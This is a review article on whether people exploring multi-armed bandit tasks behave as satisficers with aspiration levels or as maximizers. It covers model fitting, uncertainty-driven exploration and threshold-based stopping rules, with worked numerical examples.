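# Do people explore bandit tasks as satisficers? The experimental evidence

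## Bandit tasks, satisficing and how models are fitted to choices

In a bandit task, a person chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown, and can learn about an option only by choosing it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old slang term for a slot machine, and researchers still call the options "arms". Psychologists use bandit tasks to study how people divide their choices between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing the option that now looks best).

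Many theories of behaviour in bandit tasks start from a maximizer, who aims for the highest total reward. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a certain standard and searches only while none does. Psychologists call that standard the aspiration level, though many papers use "threshold" or "satisfaction level". It is hard to determine empirically whether people in these tasks are satisficers or imperfect maximizers, because the two can make identical choices for long stretches.

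### One screen of a bandit task

Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, had 451 people at the University of Amsterdam play 20 games each, with four arms and 15 trials per game. The screen showed a panel for each arm with a button under it. Two bars in each panel counted the arm's good and bad outcomes, so players did not have to remember them. The top of the screen showed the points so far and the trial and game numbers. To make the task less dry, the software presented the arms as ponds, and each choice either caught a frog or did not.

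The paper's sample screen shows a game after seven of its 15 trials. The player has tried arm 1 once, without success. Arms 2 and 3 have each been tried three times and succeeded twice. The player has not tried arm 4.

The experimenters had drawn the arms' success rates from a hump-shaped distribution centred on 50%. A player who knew this could estimate each arm's success rate by adding two successes and two failures to its real outcomes. The estimates are about 57% for arms 2 and 3, 40% for arm 1 and 50% for arm 4, which is untried. Pressing button 4 instead of 2 or 3 therefore lowers the expected score on this trial by about 0.07 points.

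In return, the player gets information. Suppose the player tries arm 4 once, keeps choosing it for the rest of the game if it succeeds, and otherwise goes back to arm 2. A success would raise the estimate for arm 4 to 60%. Over the eight remaining trials, this plan earns 4.60 points on average, against 4.57 for choosing arm 2 every time. This small gain depends on the number of trials left. With six trials left the two plans tie, and with fewer, trying arm 4 first earns less on average. On the last trial, exploring only lowers the expected score, because there are no later choices in which to use the information.

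Both plans are crude because neither lets the player react to later results. The exact solution works backwards. On the last trial, the best choice is the arm with the highest expected payoff. On the trial before, it is the arm with the highest expected total over the last two trials, and so on back to the start. Steyvers and colleagues could solve this by computer because a game of this size has only 35,876 distinct states, but nobody does it in their head. The players' average rewards fell between those of a random chooser and the exact solution, and overlapped heavily with both. This is one reason to look for simpler rules that people might be following.

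### Satisficing as a goal and as a procedure

The best known of the simpler rules comes from Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected that economic theory credited people with information and powers of calculation that they do not have. In his alternative, a person examines the options one after another and takes the first satisfactory one, where the aspiration level is the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. In *Satisficing*, a survey of later research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) trace the word "satisficing" to an article that Simon published in 1956.

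Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both acceptable, but a seller would prefer $25,000. Simon had two replies to this objection. Offers often arrive in sequence, and the seller may have to accept or refuse one before seeing the next, so an acceptance price is a practical way to decide. Alternatively, the seller may get less and less satisfaction from extra money, and hardly any above some price.

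These replies describe different people, but later writers have often conflated them. The seller whose satisfaction levels off has satisficing as a goal and wants only enough. The seller who must decide on each offer as it comes would gladly have more, but uses satisficing as a search procedure, relying on an acceptance price because comparing every possible offer is impossible or too expensive. Artinger and colleagues likewise read the aspiration level as either a preference or a way to guide a search. They also note a much looser usage, in which any decision rule that does not optimize counts as satisficing, but that definition is too broad to test.

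A satisficer sets an aspiration level, searches until an option meets it, and lowers the level if no option has met it after a while. Simon expected the level to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce.

A threshold rule of this kind can even be the best procedure available. In an appendix, Simon worked out the ideal acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is on each future day. Today's price should equal the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today and setting the best prices from tomorrow on. Artinger and colleagues point to a similar result for the "secretary problem", where the task is to pick the single best candidate from a random sequence with no going back. The best strategy is to let about 37% of the candidates pass and then take the first who beats all of them. So a maximizer may well use a threshold, and finding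 one in someone's choices does not show that the person was aiming only for a good enough option. Simon himself doubted that real sellers do such calculations. He thought they lack the information and instead start high, watch the offers and adjust.

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, replaced the goal of earning the most with the goal of performing above a threshold, and proved that the new problems are equivalent to familiar bandit problems with maximizing goals. How much a person should explore depends on exactly how the satisficing goal is defined. Under one version the chooser keeps exploring forever, and under another the chooser explores only a finite number of times.

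An experimenter can separate people whose goal is to get enough from people who settle only to save effort by telling them that another arm pays more and is just as easy to reach. Those who were saving effort should switch at once, because they no longer need to search, while the others have no reason to move.

### A worked example with two arms

Suppose one arm pays a point with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6. The chooser starts on the 0.6 arm and plays it long enough to learn roughly how often it pays.

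With an aspiration level of 0.5, the arm is good enough, so the chooser stays and gives up 0.2 points a trial, or 20 points every 100 trials. If the chooser only wanted enough, staying was not a mistake, because the goal was 50 points and the chooser got about 60. If the aspiration level was a shortcut for earning as many points as possible, the chooser lost 20 points by using it.

A chooser with an aspiration level of 0.7 rejects the 0.6 arm, tries the 0.8 arm, finds it acceptable and stays there. A maximizer also settles on the 0.8 arm, so the two look the same in later trials. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022) note in *A simple satisficing model* that, for choices in general, the first acceptable option may happen to be the best one. A chooser with an aspiration level of 0.5 would also look like a maximizer if they happened to start on the 0.8 arm.

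An aspiration level of 0.9 rules out both arms, so the chooser keeps switching between them. Splitting the trials evenly earns about 70 points per 100 trials, compared with 80 for always choosing the better arm and 60 for the chooser with a low aspiration level. If the aspiration level falls over time, as Simon proposed, the switching ends once the level is just below 0.8, because only the better arm then qualifies. A chooser who starts high and comes down slowly therefore finds the best arm without ever comparing the two. *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic* (Bendor, Kumar and Siegel, 2011) shows more generally, in a mathematical model, that satisficing can lead to optimal behaviour in the long run in one class of problems, and to sensible but less than optimal behaviour in the rest.

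The example is simpler than any real experiment because it assumes that the chooser knows the current arm's payoff rate. A real player sees only hits and misses. The 0.6 arm pays twice in a row 36% of the time, and a player who has seen only those two payoffs might think it always pays. Even someone with an aspiration level of 0.9 could therefore be content with the worse arm for a while.

### Fitting a model to one person's choices

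Experimenters can't observe a person's aspiration level, only their choices and payoffs. A person who stays on the 0.6 arm might be satisfied, might be repeating a choice out of habit, or might never have learned that the other arm is better. Researchers usually decide between such explanations by writing each one as a formula that gives a probability to every choice, then finding which formula makes the person's actual choices most probable. Wilson and Collins (2019) explain the method in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, with a bandit task as their running example.

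Most models need an account of learning. The simplest is the delta rule, which keeps a running value Q for each arm and changes it after every payoff r from that arm:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (r − Q(old))

The term in brackets is the surprise, or prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each prediction error changes the value. With α = 0.2, if an arm valued at 0.5 gives one point, its value rises to 0.6. If the arm then gives no points, its value falls to 0.48.

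The values still have to become choices. Softmax is a formula that turns them into probabilities. For two arms A and B,

P(A) = exp(β × Q(A)) / [exp(β × Q(A)) + exp(β × Q(B))]

When the parameter β is 0, the chooser picks at random, and as β grows, the chooser becomes almost certain to pick the higher-valued arm. Softmax compares the options with each other, so it suits a maximizer who sometimes makes mistakes or explores by chance. Richer models keep this basic structure but add, for instance, a bonus for arms the chooser is uncertain about, or replace softmax with Thompson sampling, which chooses using random draws from the chooser's beliefs.

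A threshold rule, which compares one value with a standard, can also be noisy. In the model Sandorf and colleagues built for shoppers and survey respondents, a person looks at the options in order and accepts one of value v with probability 1 / (1 + exp(τ − v)), where τ is the threshold. An option at the threshold has a 50% chance of being accepted, and one that is one unit above it has a 73% chance. If the person accepts none of the options, they use a second rule, such as choosing at random or taking the best option available.

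The next step is to compute the likelihood, L, the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence of choices. Suppose a softmax model has α = 0.2 and β = 5, and both arms start with a value of 0.5. A person chooses A and wins, chooses A again and loses, and then tries B. The model gives these choices the probabilities 0.50, 0.62 and 0.52, so L is their product, about 0.16. Choosing at random would produce the same sequence with probability 0.125. Over hundreds of trials, such products become too small for a computer to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities to get ln L. Fitting the model means searching for the α and β that make ln L as large as possible. The search can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best, so Wilson and Collins recommend repeating it from many random starting points.

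A model with more parameters almost always reaches a higher likelihood, whether or not it is closer to the truth. In the extreme case, a "model" with one parameter per choice would fit perfectly and explain nothing. Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty, and the model with the lowest score wins. With k parameters and n choices, the two common ones are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

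AIC and BIC can favor different models. Suppose that over 100 trials a model with two parameters reaches ln L = −50 and one with four reaches −47. AIC favors the larger model (102 against 104), while BIC favors the smaller one (about 109 against 112). BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more choices, so researchers who report only one of them have partly decided in advance how much complexity to tolerate.

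WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, is used with Bayesian fits, which yield a range of plausible parameter values rather than the single best set given by the methods above. For each choice, WAIC averages the likelihood over that range. Its penalty increases with how much the log-likelihood of each choice varies across the range. As with the other two criteria, lower scores are better.

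### Why the best model may still be a poor one

These scores only rank the models included in a comparison, so the ranking can change when the list does. Steyvers and colleagues compared guessing, win-stay lose-shift (repeating a choice after a reward and switching after none), a rule that picks the arm with the best record so far, and the exact solution. Win-stay lose-shift was the best model for about half of their players. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* compared a different list of models on games with the same design, and the best was a learner that gradually forgets old outcomes and plans only a little way ahead.

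The model that fits best can also be wrong. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri and colleagues, who simulated a learner on a task in which the good and bad arms swap places, then fitted two models to the simulated choices. One was win-stay lose-shift. The other tended to repeat recent choices and ignored rewards. The repetition model fitted better, because a learner who has found a good arm repeats its choices most of the time. But when the researchers simulated the task with the fitted repetition model, it could not follow the swap because it ignored rewards.

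This is the reason to simulate a model after fitting it. The researcher gives the model the person's fitted parameters, has it play the same task, and analyses its choices the same way as the person's. For satisficing, the informative measures are how often the player stays with an arm after a reward and after a miss, and how long the player keeps choosing a mediocre arm when a better one is available. Wilson and Collins go further and see almost no point in fitting a model of a process if the raw behaviour shows no sign of it.

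Simulation is also useful before any human data are collected. In model recovery, researchers simulate choices from each candidate model and check that the scoring method identifies the model that produced them. Wilson and Collins did this with five models over 1,000 trials. When the simulated choices were noisy, BIC correctly identified the most complex model only 30% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues got nearly perfect recovery for their four models, but their simulated players followed their rules without error, unlike real people. In parameter recovery, researchers simulate players with a known learning rate or threshold and check that fitting returns that value. Sandorf and colleagues did this successfully for their threshold.

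The value of the fitted threshold, τ, also matters when interpreting Sandorf and colleagues' model. If τ is extremely low, the person takes the first option, and if it is extremely high, every option fails and the person uses the backup rule. If that rule is to pick the best option, the model becomes a maximizing one. A good fit is therefore evidence for satisficing only if the threshold lies between these extremes, where it affects what people choose.

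Leaving a factor out of a model can distort the estimates of its other parameters. Wilson and Collins simulated players who slightly preferred one side of the screen and fitted them with a model that had no such preference. The estimates of learning rate and noise were much less accurate than when the model included the preference. Similarly, if people tend to repeat their last choice whatever reward it gave, and a threshold model has no term for that habit, the fit can attribute the repetition to a low aspiration level and wrongly identify them as satisficers.

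## Directed and random exploration

The main alternatives to satisficing are two accounts of how maximizers explore. In directed exploration, people favour an arm because they know little about it. In random exploration, they sometimes pick a worse-looking arm because their choices are noisy. Under both accounts, how much a person explores depends on how the arms compare and how uncertain the person is about them. A satisficer instead explores because the current arm is not good enough.

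### Uncertainty bonuses and Thompson sampling

Models of uncertainty represent each arm by its estimated value, Q, and by σ, the standard deviation of the chooser's beliefs about the arm's average payoff. An arm's σ is large after one try and shrinks with each further try.

The usual formula for directed exploration is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". The chooser adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's value and picks the arm with the highest total:

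total = Q + b × σ

The parameter b sets how many points of expected payoff one point of uncertainty is worth to the chooser. UCB has no noise, so the same beliefs always lead to the same choice.

In Thompson sampling, the chooser draws a random value for each arm from their beliefs about it, then picks the arm with the highest draw. If the chooser knows both arms well, the draws land close to the estimated values and the better arm usually wins. If not, the draws scatter and the worse arm wins more often. For two arms and bell-shaped beliefs,

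P(A) = Φ[(Q(A) − Q(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The square root is the total uncertainty about the two arms.

Suppose a chooser values arm A at 54 points and arm B at 50. The table gives the chance of choosing A under softmax with β = 0.25, UCB with b = 1, and Thompson sampling.

| State of knowledge | Softmax | UCB | Thompson sampling |
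|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both arms well (σ = 2 and 2) | 73% | 100% | 92% |
| Knows A well and B badly (σ = 2 and 8) | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Knows both arms badly (σ = 8 and 8) | 73% | 100% | 64% |

Softmax depends only on the 4-point difference between the estimates, so its column never changes. When the chooser knows A well and B badly, UCB gives B a total of 58 against 56 for A, so the chooser takes B despite its lower estimate. Thompson sampling never chooses B more often than A in this example, but it chooses B more often as the chooser's total uncertainty grows.

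A satisficer playing arm A with an aspiration level of 52 would stay in all three cases. If both arms paid 10 points less, the satisficer would leave A, but the other three choosers would behave as before, because a change shared by both arms cancels out in their formulas. Experimenters can therefore look for satisficing by raising or lowering every arm's payoffs by the same amount, provided people's aspiration levels do not shift too. Several have varied the overall payoff level for other reasons, but then fitted models in which it cancels out.

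### The horizon task

Players usually return to arms that have given high rewards, so they learn most about the best arms. When a player picks a little-known arm, that arm usually also looks worse, so an experimenter cannot tell whether the player wanted information or made a mistake.

*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by controlling what players saw before their first free choice. In its "horizon task", 31 Princeton students each played 320 games with two slot machines. Payouts ran from 1 to 100 points and varied around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8. The computer dictated the first four choices of every game. In some games each machine paid twice during these choices, and in others one machine paid once and the other three times. The player then had either one free choice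 or six, and knew which from the start. Past payouts stayed on the screen.

People who explore on purpose should explore more in the six-choice games, where they can use what they learn. The researchers analysed the first free choice because until then they had controlled how much each player knew about each machine. In their model, a machine's value was the average of its visible payouts, plus an information bonus if it had fewer visible payouts than the other, plus a term for any preference for one side of the screen. A noise parameter set how closely choices followed these values.

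Both the information bonus and the noise were higher in the six-choice games, the bonus for 25 of the 30 players in the analysis and the noise for 28. With six choices ahead, players picked the less-seen machine half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. The ideal player for this task also gives up points for information in the six-choice games, though fewer than the students did, and has no noise.

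The information bonus is hard to explain as satisficing. Both machines' payouts were on the screen, and an aspiration level gives no reason to prefer a machine that has paid once over one that has paid three times. The extra noise is easier to explain. A satisficer might set a higher aspiration level when six choices remain, much as Simon's ideal house seller would hold out for a higher price with many days left. They would then reject both machines more often and have to choose by some other rule, which the fitted formula would count as noise.

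Wilson and colleagues fitted the same formula, which has no aspiration level, to the players and to a simulated optimal player. Their design could have tested for one, because they set one machine's average at 40 points in some games and 60 in others. Someone with an aspiration level of 50 would often have found neither machine acceptable in the low games. The formula uses only the difference between the machines' averages, so fitting it could not reveal an aspiration level.

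*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (2017) reports that players again showed both kinds of exploration in a version of the task with losses. They also had a baseline preference for the machine they knew less about. This would fit satisficers who find any loss unacceptable and try the less familiar machine in the hope of something better, but it would also fit the common tendency to take more risks with losses than with gains.

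### Value difference and two kinds of uncertainty

Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, distinguished exploration algorithms by plotting the probability of choosing arm 1 against the difference in value between the arms. Under softmax, the curve is S-shaped and crosses 50% where the arms are equally good. An uncertainty bonus shifts the curve sideways in favour of the less-known arm. Thompson sampling does not move the crossing point but flattens the curve when the chooser is more uncertain.

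Gershman ran two experiments with two arms each. In the first, one arm paid a fixed amount and the other varied, so players were more uncertain about one arm than the other. In the second, both arms varied. Both directed and random exploration showed up in the choices, and a hybrid of the two algorithms fitted best. For two arms, the hybrid is

P(choose arm 1) = Φ(w1 × V + w2 × RU + w3 × V / TU)

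V is the value difference, Q(1) − Q(2). RU is the relative uncertainty, σ(1) − σ(2), and TU is the total uncertainty, the square root in the Thompson formula. If w3 is zero, the model is a noisy version of UCB, and if w2 is zero, it is a form of Thompson sampling. If both are zero, it behaves like softmax, and no version of the model has an aspiration level.

Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, used this equation with 31 people in a brain scanner. Players saw labels showing whether each arm was safe, paying the same amount throughout a block, or risky, paying amounts that varied around an average. Total uncertainty is the same whether the risky arm comes first or second, so comparing those two kinds of block isolates relative uncertainty. Comparing blocks of two risky arms with blocks of two safe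 arms isolates total uncertainty.

All three weights were reliably above zero. The estimates were 0.166 for w1 (standard error 0.016), 0.175 for w2 (0.021) and 0.005 for w3 (0.001). The first two weights are nearly equal, so a point of extra uncertainty attracted people about as much as a point of extra expected payoff. By these estimates, people would choose an arm about 64% of the time if it matched its rival in expected payoff but had a σ 2 points higher. The third weight multiplies a ratio, so its size is not comparable with the others.

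The evidence for random exploration was weaker in the raw choices. People chose less consistently between two risky arms than between two safe ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), which the researchers attributed to the small sample. The hybrid model still fitted better than UCB or Thompson sampling alone, and both fitted better than softmax. The hybrid also earned the most when the researchers simulated all four models on the same arms.

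Those four models were the only candidates, although the task would suit a satisficing model well. A player learns everything about a safe arm from one try. Average payoffs came from a bell curve centred on zero, so some safe arms gained points and others lost them. A satisficer content with any gain would keep a winning safe arm and leave a losing one. The hybrid model often predicts the same choices, because an untried arm starts with an expected payoff of zero. The predictions differ once a player has tried both arms and found that both gain points, because the satisficer then has no reason to switch to the better one.

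Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, found a similar mixture of strategies among 985 people across two studies. The three strategies responded to relative uncertainty, total uncertainty and value difference, and none involves an aspiration level. People who reported more physical symptoms of anxiety did less directed exploration.

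In every model of this family, noise is whatever the rest of the formula fails to predict. Some of it may be truly random, and some may come from a systematic rule that the model lacks. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) examines this distinction. If some players accept or reject arms by an aspiration level, a model that doesn't include aspiration levels will treat part of their behaviour as random exploration.

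### Cheaper ways to explore

UCB and Thompson sampling are demanding because the chooser must track a value and an uncertainty for every arm. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, looked for two less demanding strategies. In novelty exploration, a person favours an arm whose payoffs they have never seen, without working out how uncertain they are about the others. In value-free random exploration, which computer scientists call ε-greedy, a person ignores everything they know on some fraction of choices and picks any arm with equal probability. Unlike softmax noise, which seldom leads to an arm that looks terrible, a value-free choice is as likely to pick that arm as any other.

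Players in this experiment picked apples from trees, and bigger apples were worth more. Before each game, the screen showed sample apples from the three trees on offer. Some trees came with three samples, some with one and some with none, and some of the trees with one sample had a poor one. Players then picked either one apple or six. Of the 60 adults, a third received propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, a third received the dopamine blocker amisulpride, and the rest took a placebo.

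As in the horizon task, players with six picks began with less familiar and worse-looking trees than players with one pick, and earned more per pick over the whole game. They also chose the poor tree more often, although this difference only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The drug result was stronger. People on propranolol chose the poor tree less often than either of the other groups, and chose more consistently when the same trees came up again. The researchers took this as evidence that value-free exploration depends on noradrenaline.

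That reading treats a choice of the poor tree as a sign of value-free randomness, which depends on the alternatives the researchers considered. They modelled UCB with softmax noise, Thompson sampling and the two strategies that need little computation, but no rule with an aspiration level. A satisficer who would settle for a small apple and looked at the trees in no particular order would also be inconsistent and sometimes take the poor tree. Making the poor tree much worse would separate the two explanations, because a satisficer would start refusing it while value-free choices would land on it as often as before.

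*Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* (Dubois, Bowler and colleagues, 2022) reports age differences on the same task among 97 young people from London schools, in groups aged about 9, 13 and 17. Value-free exploration was more common in the younger groups and among participants with more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers fitted 12 models, none of which had an aspiration level. These were UCB, Thompson sampling and a hybrid, each fitted alone, with novelty exploration, with value-free exploration, and with both.

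Each participant in the youth study received a £7 voucher regardless of score. Their instructions were to collect as much as they could, but a child who was satisfied with a medium apple lost no money by taking it. Some satisficing would be reasonable in this setting, although the flat payment doesn't show that participants were satisficers, and the models could not have detected it.

### Choosing under time pressure

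A person can save even more effort by repeating the last choice. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, had 99 people play 40 online rounds of 20 choices among four arms. Players had unlimited time in some rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in others, where late choices earned nothing.

Hurried players earned less. Their odds of repeating their previous choice were 1.4 times as high as with unlimited time (95% interval 1.22 to 1.58), and whether they repeated it depended less on the reward it had given. They also explored less for information. In rounds where all four arms had the same average payoff but some varied more than others, the odds of choosing the most variable arm were 1.44 times as high with unlimited time as under time pressure. People took longer to choose arms they were uncertain about, which suggests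 that hurried players explored less because they lacked the time to think about uncertainty.

A satisficer could show the same changes by lowering their aspiration level when rushed. Almost any arm would then be good enough, so they would repeat choices more, respond less to the last payoff and explore less. Habit predicts much the same. Wu and colleagues modelled choices, response times and the build-up of evidence before each response, mainly from expected reward and uncertainty. None of these models had an aspiration level. The evidence model does have a decision threshold, but that is the amount of evidence a person gathers before pressing a key.

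Players in this experiment also spread their choices most widely when all four arms had the same average payoff, which could fit either maximizing or satisficing. A maximizer might do this while searching for a best arm that does not exist. In those rounds no arm averaged above the base level, while in the other three kinds of round the best arm averaged 10 points above it, so a satisficer whose aspiration level lay between the two would also have kept searching. Wu and colleagues also added a random amount between 30 and 60 points to all the rewards and removed it for the analysis. A player with a fixed aspiration level would have responded to the rewards shown on the screen, which included that amount.

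### People who seek uncertainty and people who avoid it

An uncertainty bonus should make people prefer the arm they know less about, but some experiments have found the opposite preference and others none. Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, suspected that people differ in how they respond to uncertainty and that group averages hide these differences.

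In one study, 56 people played long blocks of 96 choices between two arms, whose average payoffs jumped without warning among three levels. Stretches of eight free choices alternated with four that the computer dictated, so that what players knew about an arm did not depend only on how much they liked it. Periodically, players reported what they thought an arm was paying and how sure they were. Players ranged from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it, and each person's preference was stable from one testing day to another. Because seekers and avoiders can cancel out, a group average effect near zero does not mean that uncertainty has no effect on individuals.

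The researchers also included repetition bias and win-stay lose-shift in their model, along with expected reward and the two kinds of uncertainty. Most people showed both habits and relied on them more when more uncertain. The model needs to account for these habits because someone who keeps choosing the same arm comes to know it best, and so can appear to be avoiding uncertainty.

A satisficer can also be mistaken for someone who avoids uncertainty, and the model had no term for an aspiration level to separate the two. Someone who stays with an acceptable arm is also staying with the arm they know best, so some of the people who seem to avoid uncertainty could be satisficers. The two should differ in when they leave the arm. A satisficer should leave once its payoffs drop below a certain level, whatever they know about the other arm, while an uncertainty avoider should compare the two arms.

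In *Increased Baseline Pupil Size Linked to Uncertainty Avoidance in Decision Making* (2026), people as a group avoided uncertainty, choosing familiar arms over less familiar ones of higher value. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026), people chose which of two tables to explore. They preferred the less familiar table when they knew a fair amount about both, but this preference changed once their overall uncertainty passed a threshold, which the researchers estimated from the choices. This threshold is not an aspiration level, because it applies to uncertainty rather than payoffs.

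### How stable the measures are

If exploration strategies are lasting traits, a person's estimates should be similar from month to month and across tasks. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) tested both predictions in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*. They gave 236 people the horizon task, a two-armed task modelled on Gershman's, and a four-armed restless bandit, and 175 of them repeated everything six weeks later.

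The researchers measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when people keep the same positions relative to each other and close to 0 when the first session does not predict the second. In the horizon task, it was 0.30 for directed exploration and 0.11 for how strongly value guided people's choices. In the other two tasks, both correlations were between 0.47 and 0.51. The horizon task's values were lower partly because each measure is a difference between long and short games, and subtracting one noisy estimate from another makes the result noisier.

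Agreement between tasks was worse. People who did a lot of directed exploration in one task were hardly more likely than others to do so in another. On average, players favoured uncertain arms in the horizon and two-armed tasks but avoided them in the restless bandit. All three models used only values and uncertainties, with no aspiration level.

Witte and colleagues got better agreement by simplifying the models and combining the tasks, which gave them two general measures, one for value-guided choice and one for directed exploration. Both correlated strongly with working memory, so they may partly reflect how well people can keep track of the arms. Neither was significantly related to anxiety, depression or how exploratory people said they were, whereas Fan and colleagues found a link to anxiety in a much larger sample. Witte and colleagues argue that unreliable measures from single tasks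 may partly explain why studies of anxiety and exploration have conflicting results.

In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (2024), people who played a two-armed task with safe and risky machines over several weeks got steadily better at choosing the machine with the higher expected value.

Across the three tasks, the most stable measure that Witte and colleagues reported was how often a person switched to a different arm, which can be calculated without a model. Its correlations between sessions were 0.56 to 0.69, higher than those of any fitted exploration parameter.

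## Stopping the search when the best find is good enough

In Simon's example, a person selling a house takes the first satisfactory offer and stops looking. The nearest equivalent in a bandit task is to keep trying new options until the best one so far passes a threshold, then choose that option for the rest of the game. Unlike the seller, the player earns something from every option tried and can go back to an earlier one.

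### Choosing between a new restaurant and the best one so far

Song, Bnaya and Ma (2019), in *Sources of suboptimality in a minimalistic explore–exploit task*, studied the decision to stop searching in 49 people in the laboratory and 143 online. Each person played many sequences of 5 to 10 "days". On each day the player could eat at a random new restaurant or return to the best one found so far, and earned the rating of the restaurant chosen. The screen showed how ratings were distributed.

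Players learned everything about a restaurant in one visit, because its rating never changed. They knew equally little about all the new restaurants, so they had no reason to expect more information from one than from another. They only had to decide whether to keep exploring.

### Why the best policy switches at most once

Let r be the best rating so far, μ the average rating of a new restaurant, and m the number of days after today. If r is above average, exploring today costs r − μ points on average. In return, the new restaurant may turn out better than r, and the player can then enjoy the improvement on each of the m remaining days. Write G(r) for the average improvement, counting it as zero when the new restaurant is worse. The best policy is to explore today if

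r − μ < m × G(r)

As r rises, the loss on the left grows and the possible improvement on the right shrinks, so for every m the two sides are equal at one value of r. This value is the optimal threshold. It falls as fewer days remain, and on the last day, when m is zero, it equals μ.

The best rating so far can only rise and the threshold can only fall, so once it is right to stop exploring, it stays right. Returning to a known restaurant and exploring the day after is always a mistake, because exploring first would have made any good find available a day sooner.

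The optimal threshold depends on how many days are left, not on how many have passed. A player with four days left should be equally choosy in a 5-day sequence and a 10-day one.

### Five models of when people stop

Song and colleagues compared five models. Opt calculates the expected total from each action, as an ideal player would, but allows for noise and for a constant bias towards exploring or exploiting. The other four compare the best rating so far with a threshold θ:

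P(return to the best) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r − θ)))

This has the same form as the acceptance rule Sandorf and colleagues used for shoppers, and β sets how consistently the player follows the threshold θ. The models differ in where θ comes from.

| Model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Num | θ = a + b × days left |
| Prop | θ = a + b × (days left / length of sequence) |
| Num-V | As Num, but shifted up or down at random for each sequence |
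| Prop-V | As Prop, but shifted up or down at random for each sequence |

The researchers scored the models with AICc, a version of AIC with an extra penalty when there are few choices per parameter. Both groups of players departed from the optimal policy, even with the noise and bias that Opt allows. The threshold models described them better, a threshold tied to the proportion of days left did better than one tied to their number, and Prop-V came out best. (The journal later corrected two equations in the paper's methods section, so anyone who wants the exact formulas should use the corrected version.)

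Prop's advantage over Num is the most informative part of this result. For a given number of days left, an ideal player's threshold doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, but people's thresholds did. They seem to have judged how far through the sequence they were, which is easier than working out what a good find would be worth over the remaining days.

Song and colleagues also asked about strategy directly. Of 43 participants who described theirs in writing, 30 described a threshold.

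### One sequence under the Prop rule

In this example with invented numbers, ratings run from 1 to 5, the sequence lasts eight days, and the player has a = 2.8, b = 1.4 and β = 4. The number of days left includes the current day. On day 1 the player has to try a new restaurant, which is rated 3.4. The player tries new restaurants again on days 2 and 3, and they are rated 2.9 and 3.7.

| Day | Days left | Threshold | Best so far | Chance of returning to the best |
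|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4.03 | 3.4 | 8% |
| 3 | 6 | 3.85 | 3.4 | 14% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 52% |
| 5 | 4 | 3.50 | 3.7 | 69% |
| 6 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 7 | 2 | 3.15 | 3.7 | 90% |
| 8 | 1 | 2.98 | 3.7 | 95% |

The restaurant rated 3.7 is acceptable on day 4 but would not have been on day 2. The threshold also depends on the length of the sequence. With four days left, this player's threshold would be 3.92 in a 5-day sequence and 3.36 in a 10-day one, so the player would usually reject a restaurant rated 3.6 in the short sequence and settle for it in the long one.

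The V models add variation in a player's thresholds from one sequence to the next. In the plain Prop model, the noise is independent from day to day. A player who returns to the 3.7 restaurant on day 4 has only a 48% chance of returning on all four remaining days, so the model predicts frequent switching back and forth. If every threshold is 0.4 lower throughout the sequence, that chance rises to 85%. In another sequence with thresholds 0.4 higher, the same player would probably still be looking on day 5. This variation makes people look inconsistent when their sequences are compared, although they may be consistent within each one.

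The cause of shifts in the threshold is less clear. If aspiration levels adjust to experience, as Simon expected, a poor run of restaurants might make a player less choosy for the rest of the sequence. None of the five models lets the threshold change in response to ratings already seen, and Prop-V would treat such an adjustment as random variation.

### Drawing cards from a deck

A similar experiment used longer games and compared a wider range of rules. Sang, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Threshold Rules Solve Explore/Exploit Trade-offs in a Resource Accumulation Search Task*, had 191 psychology students at Indiana University play 30 games of 20 turns. On each turn a player either flipped a new card from a deck or clicked on a card already face up, and scored the number on it. Players knew that every number from 1 to 99 was equally likely. After each game they saw their score and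 what the optimal strategy would have earned with the same cards.

For these cards μ is 50 and G(r) is (99 − r)(100 − r)/198. The optimal threshold is about 81 at the start, 76 on turn 11, 69 on turn 16, 58 on turn 19 and 50 on the last turn. An optimal player whose best card on turn 16 is a 65 keeps drawing, but goes back to the 65 if nothing better has turned up by turn 18, when the threshold is about 63. The optimal strategy returned to an earlier card in about 9% of the games. Players did so in 27%, as one would expect if their thresholds dropped faster than the optimal one.

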